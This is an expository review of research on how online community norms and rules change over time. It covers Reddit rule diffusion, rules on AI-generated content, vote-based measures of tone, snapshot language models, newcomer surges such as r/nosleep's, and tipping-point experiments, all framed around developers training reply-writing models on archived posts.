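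Rules also spread between related subreddits. The odds that one subreddit would copy another's rule on off-topic posts were about 2.3 times as high if the two shared a moderator. But sharing a moderator made copying less likely for rules on harassment and advertising, perhaps because moderators have to adapt those to each community. Subreddits on similar topics copied several kinds of rule from each other, especially those on off-topic posts and spam. Sharing many users never significantly increased copying and sometimes reduced it.

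Three events on Reddit or in US politics had quite different effects:

- **The May 2018 redesign.** The odds of adopting a rule on politics were about eight times as high in the period that followed, and subreddits also became more likely to adopt Broad Regulation.
- **The June 2020 crackdown.** Reddit introduced a site-wide policy on hate speech and banned r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters. The odds of copying another subreddit's hate-speech rule then fell by about 73%, although Basic Civility spread faster.
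- **January 2021, after the US election and the attack on the Capitol.** No regime spread significantly faster, and subreddits became less likely to copy several kinds of rule, including those on sexual or violent content.

These results compare periods, so other events at the time could have contributed. Van Koevering and colleagues explain the 2020 result by arguing that subreddits had less need to copy a hate-speech rule once Reddit enforced one itself. Somebody who counted only local rules might have concluded that communities were losing interest in restricting hate speech, even though the standard they had to meet was becoming stricter.

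### What happens after a rule changes

Fang and colleagues studied whether discussions change when the rules do. They mapped who commented on whose posts before and after each rule change, and compared each subreddit with another that had many of the same active users but had not changed its rules. Each extra rule about community values, such as respect for others, was associated with about 0.8 more connections per user, and each extra restriction on content with about 0.6 more. The paper's discussion presents these as increases of 79% and 57%, but the regression estimated changes in the number of connections, not percentage changes. Rules about the structure of posts were associated with roughly 20% more posts and comments and with tighter clusters of users.

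The evidence for these effects is modest. Five of the 33 effects in the main analysis were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. Moderators may also add rules because a community is becoming livelier, rather than the rules making it livelier. Whatever the cause, if members reply more after a rule change, developers who use replies as acceptance signals can't interpret reply counts the same way before and after it.

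Leibmann and colleagues studied what members thought of their moderators by using a language model to classify 3.8 million posts and comments about community governance as positive, neutral or negative. They then compared the months after a new rule was added with the year before, using 6,645 additions that they could date to within a week. Just after the addition, the positive share was 0.61 percentage points higher and the negative share 0.77 points lower. These improvements are small, since 11% of such comments are positive and 32% negative in a typical community. They had faded after about six months.

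Leibmann and colleagues suspect that members were partly responding to the sign that moderators were paying attention. That is plausible, but this part of the study had no comparison group of subreddits without a new rule. A return to the old level of approval is also weak evidence about the norm itself, because members might have stopped caring about the rule or grown so used to it that they no longer mentioned it.

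### The spread of rules on AI-generated content

Rules about AI show how quickly communities can respond to something new. Lloyd and colleagues collected the rules of the same 227,737 subreddits in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's launch, and again in November 2024. The number with a rule on AI rose from 1,348 (0.6%) to 2,808 (1.2%). Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. Communities about art and celebrities were especially likely to have such rules, and the most common reasons were quality and authenticity. In the full November 2024 collection, 55% of AI rules banned AI outright, 24% banned some uses, and 18% required disclosure.

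*Does Your Sub-reddit Allow AI-Generated Content?* (2026), a University of Washington student project by r/under_the_algorithm, followed up in May 2026 and found AI rules in 706 of 4,335 subreddits with more than 100,000 members, or about 16%. The project covered a wider group than the largest 1%, so this figure doesn't mean that adoption has stopped since 2024. But it reports that adoption fell among video game and celebrity communities after 2024, so even some of these recent rules may already be gone.

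*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

Programmers' communities adopted rules on AI later but very quickly. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied open-source projects, which publish their source code and often accept contributions from volunteers. These projects usually record every edit to their files, so researchers don't need to infer dates from occasional snapshots. Of 92 files devoted to AI policy, contributors created 8 in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and they had already revised 51% of them. Some revisions made quality checks stricter, while others clarified disclosure rules or extended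 the policies to new activities, such as reviewing code.

The norm itself was nearly the reverse of Reddit's. In a broader set of 281 policies, Hora and colleagues found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and only 14.9% forbade it, though 67.3% required a high level of human involvement. Even within Reddit, communities can adopt opposite rules. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) reports that r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated images, while r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether an image was made with AI. A model trained on the average norm across communities would get the rules wrong in many of them.

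A ban on all AI-generated text is an unusual norm for an archive-trained model because it concerns who wrote a post, not what it contains. A reply could have a very high acceptance density and still break the rule because a machine wrote it. Retraining on newer posts therefore won't make the model's replies acceptable in a community with such a ban.

### Written rules and actual practice

A community may write a rule after its members have already adopted the norm, so dating the norm from the rule can place it too late. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that the ban followed months of heated debate and earlier attempts at restriction. The previous guideline had only forbidden generating new articles from scratch. But one editor told Adair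 (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that "LLM text has been really frowned upon for a while".

A community can also adopt a rule before its members agree on it. German Wikipedia adopted a broader ban in February 2026 by 208 votes to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* (2026). About a third of the voters opposed it, so some editors may still have considered AI-assisted text acceptable after the rule took effect.

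Rule histories also miss changes in enforcement like the one on Stack Overflow. Van Koevering and colleagues acknowledge that two subreddits with the same categories of rules may enforce very different norms, and Leibmann and colleagues did not measure enforcement. Researchers who want to date unwritten norms have to look at posts, votes and removals instead.

Rules against AI-generated content are especially hard to enforce. In interviews for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), 15 Reddit moderators described writing such rules but having no reliable way to detect the content, so they relied on rules of thumb. Posts they miss stay up and collect votes and replies like any others. A developer who treats every remaining post in a subreddit with such a rule as accepted may train a model on text that the moderators would have removed if they had recognized it.

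## What archived posts and votes show about the pace of change

Few subreddit rules state how formal or sarcastic a comment may be, but members upvote some tones and downvote others. Researchers can therefore use archived votes to identify norms that no moderator has written down. But a comment's score also depends on its argument and how early it appeared, so they have to separate the effect of tone from everything else.

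### Approval of tone in ValueScope

*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) isolated tone by comparing comments with rewritten versions of the same comments. It covered 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance from 2019 to 2023, and examined six dimensions of tone: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity.

For each dimension, the language model Llama 3 rewrote a comment at five levels while keeping its content. For politeness, the levels ranged from very rude to very polite. A classifier then compared pairs of comments and judged which was more polite, and a comment's politeness score was the share of comparisons it won. A model trained on the subreddit's real votes predicted the net upvotes each version would have received under the same post at the same time.

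In the paper's example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5. Because nothing else has changed, the method attributes the three extra points to formality. Repeating this for many comments produces a curve of approval against behaviour, which social scientists call a return potential curve. Its highest point marks the tone that members reward most. Members of r/askscience most reward serious and supportive comments.

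An original and its rewrite, each with a predicted score, form a preference pair, so these results bear directly on models that write replies. But the votes are predicted by a model that is often wrong. Given two real comments, it picked the higher-scoring one in 73.9% of cases from the comment, the post's title and the time. Accuracy fell to about 66% without the time and about 62% with the comment alone, so much of what the model learned was about timing.

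Experts thought 71% of the rewrites could have appeared in the subreddit, compared with 91% of real comments. The rewrites were less convincing in some subreddits than in others. In politics, experts took only 13% of them for human writing, compared with 73% of real comments.

### Norm intensity and crystallization

Park and colleagues used two measures from earlier social science to ask which norms are likely to change. Norm intensity is how strongly a community approves or disapproves of a behaviour. Crystallization is how much agreement there is about it. They calculated both from the predicted scores:

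$$NI_{i,t} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \psi(a_j) \qquad\qquad CR_{i,t} = \frac{n}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(\psi(a_j) - NI_{i,t}\big)^2}$$

The symbols are:

- $i$, a band of behaviour, such as "somewhat sarcastic", and $t$, a period
- $a_1, \dots, a_n$, a sample of comments in that band and period
- $\psi(a_j)$, the predicted score of comment $a_j$

Intensity is the average predicted score, and crystallization is one divided by the variance of the scores. Four comments with scores of 2, 2, 4 and 4 have an intensity of 3 and a crystallization of 1. If the scores were 0, 0, 6 and 6, the intensity would still be 3, but the crystallization would fall to 1/9.

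The researchers then tested whether these measures predicted the change in intensity between 2019–2020 and 2021–2023. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in that change that the regression accounts for.

| Dimension | $R^2$, intensity alone | $R^2$, both measures | Intensity coefficient, alone | Intensity coefficient, with crystallization | Crystallization coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
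| Politeness | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| Formality | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| Sarcasm | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| Supportiveness | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Verbosity | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.57 | 2.57 | −0.35 |

All the coefficients were statistically significant. Park and colleagues conclude that norms change most when members feel strongly but disagree. A developer could use this finding to retrain a model first on the norms most likely to shift. But even for humour, the two measures leave 72% of the variation unexplained, and crystallization adds almost no explanatory power except for politeness and supportiveness.

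The study defines change as the earlier intensity minus the later one, so a positive coefficient means the most approved behaviours lost the most approval. For humour, each additional point of approval in 2019–2020 went with an additional half-point loss afterwards.

Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. If a temporary swing in voting made some behaviours look unusually popular in the first period, they would tend to look less popular in the second, even if the norm had not changed. Such swings could produce a coefficient of 0.5 if they accounted for half the variance in the first period's intensities. Scores that vary widely also give less reliable averages, which might explain part of the crystallization result.

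Crystallization is an imperfect measure of agreement because it compares the predicted scores of different comments, not the votes on a single comment. A comment with 50 upvotes and 50 downvotes has the same net score as one with no votes.

### The 2020 election and the split in r/wallstreetbets

In r/republican and r/democrats, approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply in the second half of 2020, around the US presidential election, and then declined until 2023. In r/libertarian, the election had less effect, but approval of supportiveness increased over the whole period. If these are changes in norms, some norms can shift within six months and then take more than two years to shift back. A model trained on votes from late 2020 would have learned a temporary preference.

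More voting could also explain part of the peak. Intensity is an average of predicted scores, and an election probably brings more people to political subreddits to vote on comments, which raises scores for many kinds of comment. The comments also differ from one period to the next, so some of the change in intensity may be virtual drift. Scoring one fixed set of comments as if members had posted them on different dates would come closer to measuring real drift.

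In 2021, members who disliked the culture of r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for risky trades and profane jokes, founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. After the split, the new subreddit's norms became more supportive and less humorous, closer to those of r/stocks and r/pennystocks, while r/wallstreetbets became less supportive and more humorous.

Departures alone could have caused this, because if the members who wanted serious discussion leave, the remaining voters will be fonder of jokes even if nobody has changed their mind. But people also adjust to the community they are posting in. Users who posted in both r/wallstreetbets and r/stocks were more formal in r/stocks by 0.131, while the formality of those who posted in both r/wallstreetbets and its offshoot differed by only 0.018. The same person can follow different norms on the same day, so a member's history elsewhere is a poor guide to what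 this community accepts.

An archive-trained model can still be right after approval drops. Suppose the funny version of a reply used to score three points more than the serious one and now scores one point more. People still prefer the funny version, so a model trained on the older preference pairs would still rank the two correctly. It would rank them wrongly only if the order reversed, and ValueScope's averages don't show how often that happened.

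### Monthly language models and members who stop adapting

Changes in language are easier to date than changes in approval, because every post has a timestamp. Researchers can train a separate small language model on each month's posts, called a snapshot language model, and test how well it predicts a given post. The usual measure is cross-entropy:

$$H(d, M_t) = -\frac{1}{|d|} \sum_{b \in d} \log_2 p_t(b)$$

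The symbols are:

- $d$, a post, and $|d|$, the number of pairs of neighbouring words in it
- $M_t$, the model trained on month $t$
- $p_t(b)$, the probability that this model gives to word pair $b$

A lower cross-entropy means the post is closer to that month's language. For example, the post "solid tip mate" contains the pairs "solid tip" and "tip mate". If January's model gives them probabilities of 1/64 and 1/4, the cross-entropy is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 bits. If June's model gives both pairs a probability of 1/4, the cross-entropy is (2 + 2)/2 = 2 bits. The post fits June better because "solid tip" has become a common phrase. However, cross-entropy also rises when members discuss something new, so a high value doesn't show that they would disapprove of the post.

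Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues introduced this approach in *No Country for Old Members* (2013), a study of two beer-review communities. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, summarizes the result as a two-stage life cycle. New members learn the community's language and readily take up new terms. Later they stop adapting, while the language keeps changing.

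Members typically stopped keeping up with changes in the community's language about a third of the way through their time there. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a linguist's blog post about the study, this was true whether they stayed for one year or ten. A member who stayed for six years would therefore have kept up for about two and used increasingly dated language for the other four.

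Oddly, the turning point depends on a departure that hasn't happened yet, possibly because losing touch with a community's language is an early sign of losing interest in it. Consistent with this, the 2013 study found that members' early language helped to predict how long they would stay. Members do not necessarily lose the ability to adapt. *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (2016) cites research showing that users explore more communities as they mature and adopt the language of those they join.

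Recent posts can still use old language. If long-standing members write a large share of last month's posts, a model trained to write replies from that month alone will still learn some old vocabulary. Giving more weight to members with high reputation could make this worse, since reputation takes time to earn.

### Convergence on hateful language on Gab

Mathew, Illendula and colleagues (2019), in *Hate begets Hate*, used snapshot models to study about 21 million posts from Gab, a very loosely moderated social network launched in August 2016. For each month, they gave every account a hate score based on its use of 187 hateful words and phrases and on the accounts it followed or reposted. They trained one model on the posts of high-scoring accounts and another on those of low-scoring accounts, and tested both on all of that month's posts.

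Mathew and colleagues begin their analysis in October 2016. From around May 2017, the posts were closer to the language of the high-scoring accounts, so the reversal took about seven months. The researchers suggest that the whole community was adopting language more like that of its hateful users.

A change in who posted the most could produce the same result. The test posts included the ones used to train the two models, so if high-scoring accounts wrote a growing share of Gab's posts, the model trained on their posts would have predicted the full set better even if nobody else had changed. In a separate comparison, users who were hateful in most months posted 4.3 times as often as consistently non-hateful users. Testing both models only on accounts not used to train them would have given a clearer answer.

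Reply speed on Gab can also be a misleading sign of acceptance. Hateful posts received their first reply after 7.2 hours on average, compared with 10.4 hours for other posts, but 92% of those first replies came from hateful users. A developer who treated quick replies as a sign of community acceptance would mostly be measuring acceptance by hateful users.

### Conversion and replacement

A community can change through conversion, when existing members behave differently, or through replacement, when people with other habits take their place. After conversion, a member's old posts no longer represent what that member would write or approve of today. Old posts may still represent the veterans accurately after replacement, and the community then contains both an older and a newer norm.

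Overall averages can mislead about how members change, as they did for comment length on Reddit. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average comment became 20% shorter between 2007 and 2014. Yet members who joined in 2008 wrote comments 16% longer in 2014 than in their first year, and those who joined in 2010 wrote comments 11% longer. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

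Researchers can also mistake a change in who remains for a change in how individuals behave. Users who had been on Reddit longer posted more often, which suggested that people became more active with experience. But when Barbosa and colleagues also grouped users by how long they stayed, they found that the less active ones had left sooner. Comment length did change during individuals' time on the site, so researchers need to check each habit separately.

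*Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2020) applies a similar analysis to politics. It uses 5.1 billion Reddit comments to place 10,006 subreddits on a left–right scale, based only on which users commented in which subreddits. Far-left and far-right subreddits accounted for 2.8% of political comments in January 2015 and 24.8% in November 2016. Polarization, measured as the average distance from the centre of the scale, then fell somewhat but never returned to its earlier level.

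Few individuals moved that far. In a typical 12-month comparison before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% of active users had shifted by at least one standard deviation towards either extreme. The figure peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. To compare the contributions of newcomers and existing users, the yearly change in average polarization can be split into two parts:

$$A_t - A_{t-1} = w\,(n_t - A_{t-1}) + (1-w)\,(e_t - A_{t-1})$$

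The symbols are:

- $A_t$, the average polarization of political comments in year $t$
- $n_t$ and $e_t$, the averages for that year's newcomers and for existing users
- $w$, the newcomers' share of political comments

In 2016, $w$ was 0.38. Waller and Anderson found that the total change was 2.17 times what it would have been if newcomers had arrived at the 2015 average, which would make the first term zero. The second term therefore accounted for 1/2.17, or 46%, of the change, and newcomers contributed the other 54%.

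Replacement therefore accounted for slightly more of the change than existing users did. Every group of existing users, sorted by the year they first commented on politics, also became more polarized in 2016. Their 46% share may not all come from individuals becoming more polarized, because the average also rises if moderate users stop commenting or extreme ones comment more. Some of the "newcomers" had been on Reddit for years and were new only to its political subreddits.

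Polarization on the right rose from 2.12 to 3.55 standard deviations in the year to November 2016, while on the left it hardly changed. In *Quantifying social media's social structure*, a later account of the work, Waller and Anderson add that users who arrived in 2017 and 2018 were less polarized than the 2016 arrivals but more polarized than earlier groups. A single wave of arrivals therefore doesn't show where a community will settle.

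These results show where people comment, not what they approve of. The method gives each subreddit one fixed position for the whole period, so it can't detect whether a subreddit became more extreme. The rise of other right-wing forums might not have affected a model trained separately for r/Conservative, but for a model trained on all of Reddit's political comments, the mix would have been very different by the end of 2016.

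Gab provides some evidence for conversion. The number of high-scoring accounts jumped in December 2017, when Twitter banned several prominent users. Mathew and colleagues found that only 262 (2.3%) of the 11,326 high-scoring accounts in December had joined that month. Most of the increase therefore came from existing accounts, though some may have joined only a few weeks earlier. An account's score could also rise because of the people it followed or reposted, even if its own language stayed the same.

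### Three decades of toxicity

Some patterns of online conversation have changed little since before the web. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, starting with Usenet in 1989. The study used Google's Perspective API, a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful, and counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6.

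In news discussions, 9% of comments were toxic on Usenet from 1992 to 2005, 9% on Reddit in 2018, and 7% on Twitter from 2020 to 2022. Rates varied much more between platforms, from 2% on Telegram to 19% on Voat, a loosely moderated site similar to Reddit. Longer conversations were generally more toxic, and the only clear exception was Usenet's politics groups. Toxicity stayed roughly level throughout a conversation.

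This is good evidence that some aspects of online behaviour don't change quickly. An old archive may still be a reasonable guide to how arguments develop, and choosing an archive from the wrong community could do more harm than choosing one from the wrong decade.

These percentages of rude comments are weaker evidence that norms are stable. They mostly compare different communities at different times, and each covers a whole dataset, which for Usenet's news groups means 13 years. A rise and a fall within those years could cancel out. The same present-day classifier also scored every comment, so the percentages don't show whether members' own standards changed. If 9% of comments were rude by today's standards in both 1995 and 2018, members may have tolerated most of them in 1995 but objected to them in 2018.

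Avalle and colleagues examined approval on five platforms and found that likes and upvotes never increased with toxicity above the 0.6 threshold. They didn't report how that relationship changed over time, which a developer would need to know.

### How the speeds compare

The table shows how fast each kind of behaviour changed. The time spans depend partly on how finely the researchers divided the data. ValueScope used six-month intervals, so it could not have detected a change that began and reversed within a few weeks.

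| What changed | Where | Size of change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes on humour and support | r/republican and r/democrats | Steep rise, then decline | About 6 months up, over 2 years down |
| Closeness to hateful accounts' language | Gab | Hateful accounts' model became the better fit | About 7 months |
| Share of political comments in far-left and far-right subreddits | Reddit | 2.8% to 24.8% | 22 months |
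| Average comment length | Reddit | Down 20% | 7 years |
| Toxic share of news comments | Usenet, later Reddit and Twitter | 9%, later 7% to 9% | Over a decade |

Only the votes measure approval, but they are the least certain evidence because a model predicted them. If the election result is even roughly right, approval can shift in half the time that a large subreddit's written rules typically stay the same. A developer who waits for a rule change before retraining could miss that shift in approval.

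The effect on a model that writes replies depends on what has changed. If only vocabulary has changed, its replies will sound dated but may still be welcome. If members now prefer a different tone, replies in the old tone will lose votes even if their wording is current. A change in where people comment may have no effect on a model that serves one subreddit, unless the new arrivals start voting there too.

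## What a surge of newcomers does to norms

The best-known story about new arrivals changing a community comes from Usenet. Every September, first-year university students got access to the network and annoyed its regular users with badly formatted posts and repetitive questions until they learned the conventions or left. Then commercial services began connecting their subscribers, and new people arrived all year round. Regular users called this "the September that never ended", or Eternal September. People still use the phrase for any newcomer surge, a large, fast inflow of members who haven't yet learned a community's norms.

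Accounts disagree about when AOL reached Usenet. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) places its arrival in September 1993, as many other accounts do. But *Do we misremember Eternal September?* (Driscoll, 2023) dates the opening of AOL's Usenet gateway to 28 February 1994, after weeks of testing. A Usenet user had already joked in January 1994 that September 1993 would go down in history as the September that never ended. Nobody in that discussion mentioned AOL, though some recalled earlier alarm about gateways from other services, such as CompuServe.

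Driscoll also doubts the usual moral. AOL's software made quoting earlier messages difficult, and it didn't show new posts immediately, so some subscribers sent the same message several times. Teaching people the norms would not have fixed either problem. Usenet already had a reputation for hostility to outsiders, and its regular users insulted AOL subscribers in particular. In Driscoll's view, Usenet failed to accommodate the newcomers, who went on to form communities on the web.

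### When newcomers outnumber their teachers

People usually take the story to mean that norms fail when newcomers arrive faster than a community can teach them. A simple model of growth helps to show what "faster" would have to mean. Lin and colleagues proposed it to explain why some subreddits kept growing after a surge while others levelled off:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-p)\,M_t + c$$

The symbols are:

- $M_t$, the number of active members in month $t$
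- $p$, the share of members who leave each month
- $c$, the number of people who join each month

If $c$ people join each month and a fraction $p$ of members leave, membership settles at $c/p$, where as many people join as leave. The share of members who joined that month is then $p$, however large $c$ is. For example, if 20% of members leave each month and 1,000 people join, the community settles at 5,000 members, of whom 20% are new. If arrivals then rise permanently to 10,000 a month, the community has 14,000 members in the first month of the surge, and 71% of them are new. That share falls to 47% in the second month, 26% in the sixth and 21% in the twelfth, as membership grows towards 50,000.

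A permanent rise in arrivals need not permanently disrupt a community's norms, provided that newcomers learn them within a month or so and can then set an example for others. The danger is greatest at the start, because if the first wave learns its habits mostly from other newcomers, it will pass those habits on.

### How r/nosleep survived

On r/nosleep, a subreddit for original horror stories, everyone must act as if the stories are true. A newcomer can break this rule just by asking whether a story really happened. On 7 May 2014, Reddit made r/nosleep a default subreddit, so every new account joined it automatically. It had gained about 240,000 members in the four years before the change, and a year after it had more than 2 million.

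Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed people from the community and concluded that it had survived without major incident. They gave three explanations:

- **Active, well-coordinated moderators.** The moderators recruited more help before the surge, trained the recruits and enforced the rules strictly.
- **A shared sense of community.** Ordinary members explained the rules to newcomers, reported inappropriate comments and downvoted people who broke the norms.
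- **Technical systems.** The subreddit limited how often a writer could post a story, and Reddit's AutoModerator program acted on obvious violations.

According to the researchers' summary for the Community Data Science Collective, the moderators coordinated in a private subreddit and were largely uncompromising, even though they often found it difficult to punish members.

This is useful evidence about how a community can cope, but the researchers chose r/nosleep because it had coped. A subreddit that collapsed might have had equally committed moderators. Interviews are also likely to miss people who quit because they disliked the change.

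The membership figures also exaggerate the surge, because many of the new members had done nothing except open a Reddit account. Lin and colleagues counted the people who commented each month and found that r/nosleep's number jumped when it became a default but grew by only about 8% over the following year. The number on r/dataisbeautiful tripled in the year after its own change. The moderators of r/nosleep probably still had new people to teach every month while its number was nearly level, because in the growth model membership is level when as many people leave as join.

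### Ten subreddits before and after the change

The r/nosleep researchers ended their paper by proposing their explanations for future testing. Lin and colleagues, a separate group at Stanford, provided a quantitative test the following year. They analysed 45.7 million comments from r/nosleep and nine other subreddits that Reddit had made default in July 2013 or May 2014. Because Reddit's administrators usually chose the date, the researchers could compare each community before and after a surge that its members had not caused. They used four measures:

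- **Votes.** The average comment score fell by 0.35 points in the first six months, compared with the year before. In the next twelve months it was 0.30 points above the earlier level.
- **Complaints.** The share of comments with phrases such as "shitpost" or "stupid post" fell by about 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower.
- **Language.** A statistical model sorted each subreddit's comments into topics. The mix of topics remained as different from the rest of Reddit as before.
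- **Attention.** As the number of active users grew, their comments gathered under a smaller share of the posts.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the communities kept their quality and identity, and that surviving a surge is common. Kiene and Hill (2017), in *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, welcomed the result as support for the r/nosleep findings. The study directly supports one of the three explanations, moderation. Scores were 0.61 points higher in months when moderators removed an unusually large share of comments, about 10% or more. The study did not measure members' sense of community or compare subreddits with different technical systems.

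The measures are also imperfect. Scores can rise simply because more people vote, as may have happened in political subreddits around the 2020 election. Lin and colleagues found that scores rose steadily and complaints fell slightly on r/facepalm, which never became a default. They interpret this as consistent with their main results. But if scores were rising anyway, the later recovery on the default subreddits might have had nothing to do with newcomers learning the norms. The earlier dip on those subreddits is more informative, because r/facepalm had no major dips.

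The language measure would miss many changes in norms. A horror forum can keep discussing horror while its members stop pretending the stories are true. A subreddit could also move to new topics and stay equally far from the Reddit average, because the measure compares it with other communities and not with its own past.

The most serious gap is that Lin and colleagues did not separate newcomers' votes from those of established members. As they point out, this means they can't say whether scores recovered because the comments improved or because newcomers outvoted everyone else.

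### Learning the norm before the first comment

How many newcomers a community can teach depends on how they learn. If established members have to correct each person individually, ten times as many arrivals means ten times as much work, but any number of newcomers can learn by reading the same threads.

Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, found that newcomers adapt to a community's norms mainly through reading, or something like it. They studied 65 political subreddits between April 2017 and February 2018. Each subreddit's toxicity level was stable for at least three months and clearly different from the average for political subreddits. They classified toxic comments with Google's Perspective API and compared newcomers' comments at different stages to separate four processes.

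The third column of the table shows how far each process moved newcomers towards the norm for every percentage point a subreddit differed from the average. The last two columns show the effects in percentage points for two contrasting subreddits.

| Process | Comparison | Points per point of difference | r/NeutralPolitics | r/uncensorednews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Joiners' comments elsewhere in the month before, against those of people who did not join | 0.28 | −2.9 | +4.2 |
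| Learning before the first post | Joiners' first comment, against their own earlier comments elsewhere | 0.59 | −13.2 | +10.4 |
| Retention | First comments of people who commented again that month, against those of people who did not | 0.10 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Learning after the first post | All first-month comments of people who commented again, against their first comment | About 0 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

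On r/NeutralPolitics, 4.2% of comments were toxic, compared with 22.2% across political subreddits. The people who joined were already slightly more civil than others, but most of the difference appeared in their first comment there. On r/uncensorednews, newcomers adjusted by becoming more toxic. Neither retention nor later learning had a statistically significant effect in either subreddit.

Newcomers also did not bring the norm to other political subreddits, where their comments were about as toxic in the month after joining as before.

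These results weaken the usual lesson of Eternal September, since newcomers who adjust before they post need little correction. But Rajadesingan and colleagues selected periods in which monthly toxicity varied by no more than two percentage points, so their study would have excluded any period in which a surge overwhelmed a subreddit's norm. The results explain how norms survive ordinary turnover, but they may not hold when most of the comments a newcomer reads are by other newcomers.

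Norms about toxicity are also easy to pick up quickly. Rajadesingan and colleagues say that r/nosleep's rule about believing the stories probably takes longer to learn. Some of the "newcomers" in their study may have read a subreddit for months before commenting, whereas someone whose new account joined r/nosleep automatically might comment on the first story they saw.

AutoModerator could explain part of the result for civil subreddits. It removes some comments within seconds, and the researchers could not recover most of those, so a newcomer's first comment may be missing from the data. However, these removals can't explain why newcomers to unusually toxic subreddits became more toxic.

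*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a quasi-experiment on Reddit, does find that users learn after posting. Those who received upvotes later broke fewer norms than they otherwise would have, and the effect was stronger for newer accounts. The two studies are compatible, since someone who already uses Reddit may be able to judge a political subreddit's tone by reading it, while someone new to Reddit still has to learn basic conventions.

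### Posting the rules

If people learn before they post, showing them the rules at that point should help. Matias (2019), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, tested this with the moderators of r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers. The subreddit had a more or less constant influx of newcomers, and its moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments in the month before the experiment.

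For 29 days in August and September 2016, a program randomly chose which discussions in a subreddit would have a message fixed at the top. The message, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, said that the subreddit's 1,200 moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. The moderators changed the subreddit's page code so that they could not see which discussions had the message.

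The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Posting the rules made a newcomer's comment about 8 percentage points more likely to comply, from a baseline of 52.5%. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

Together these effects can mean more work for moderators. Without the message, 100 newcomer comments would include about 48 that broke the rules. With it, there would be 170 comments, and about 67 would break the rules. The community gets nearly twice as many acceptable comments from newcomers, but its moderators have 40% more to remove. An earlier analysis by Matias (2016) found a similar increase in removals from ordinary discussions (36%).

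That analysis also included 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where posting the rules reduced newcomers' comments by 65.5%. The message in those sessions was longer and included instructions on how students and academics could display their credentials, which might have made other people feel unwelcome. The cause of the reversal is unclear, because there were only 24 sessions and the message differed from the one in ordinary discussions.

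Because the program assigned the message at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the comparisons above. Matias could observe only people who commented, so he couldn't tell whether the rules changed what individuals wrote or who decided to write. Either change would happen before the first post, which fits the results from political subreddits. The experiment measured compliance by what moderators removed, so it doesn't show whether newcomers voted differently after reading the rules.

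### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Teaching can fail if enough people hold to a different convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many people that takes in an artificial setting. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired group members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on a single name.

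The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

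The change can be so abrupt because players become much more likely to switch as the new name spreads. In the researchers' model, players remember about 12 recent encounters and choose the name most likely to match their partner's. If 15% of partners use the new name, the chance that it makes up at least 7 of a player's last 12 encounters is about 0.07%. If 25% use it, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly 20 times as high. Each player who switches makes the new name more common. Below the tipping point, players who switch go back to the old name before enough others join them.

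Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and there are several reasons why it may not apply to a forum:

- The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, but members of r/nosleep value the pretence that the stories are true.
- Players lost money whenever they failed to match. A forum member can ignore a new habit at little cost.
- Everyone in the game had an equal chance of meeting everyone else. On a forum, votes decide which posts many people see, and moderators can remove the others.
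- The confederates all promoted the same alternative and never gave in. Newcomers to a forum bring a variety of habits, and many adapt.

The first, second and fourth differences suggest that an ordinary surge would need to exceed 25% to overturn a norm. The third could raise or lower that threshold, because a small group that votes together might decide what everyone reads, but a few moderators might also be able to hold back a majority.

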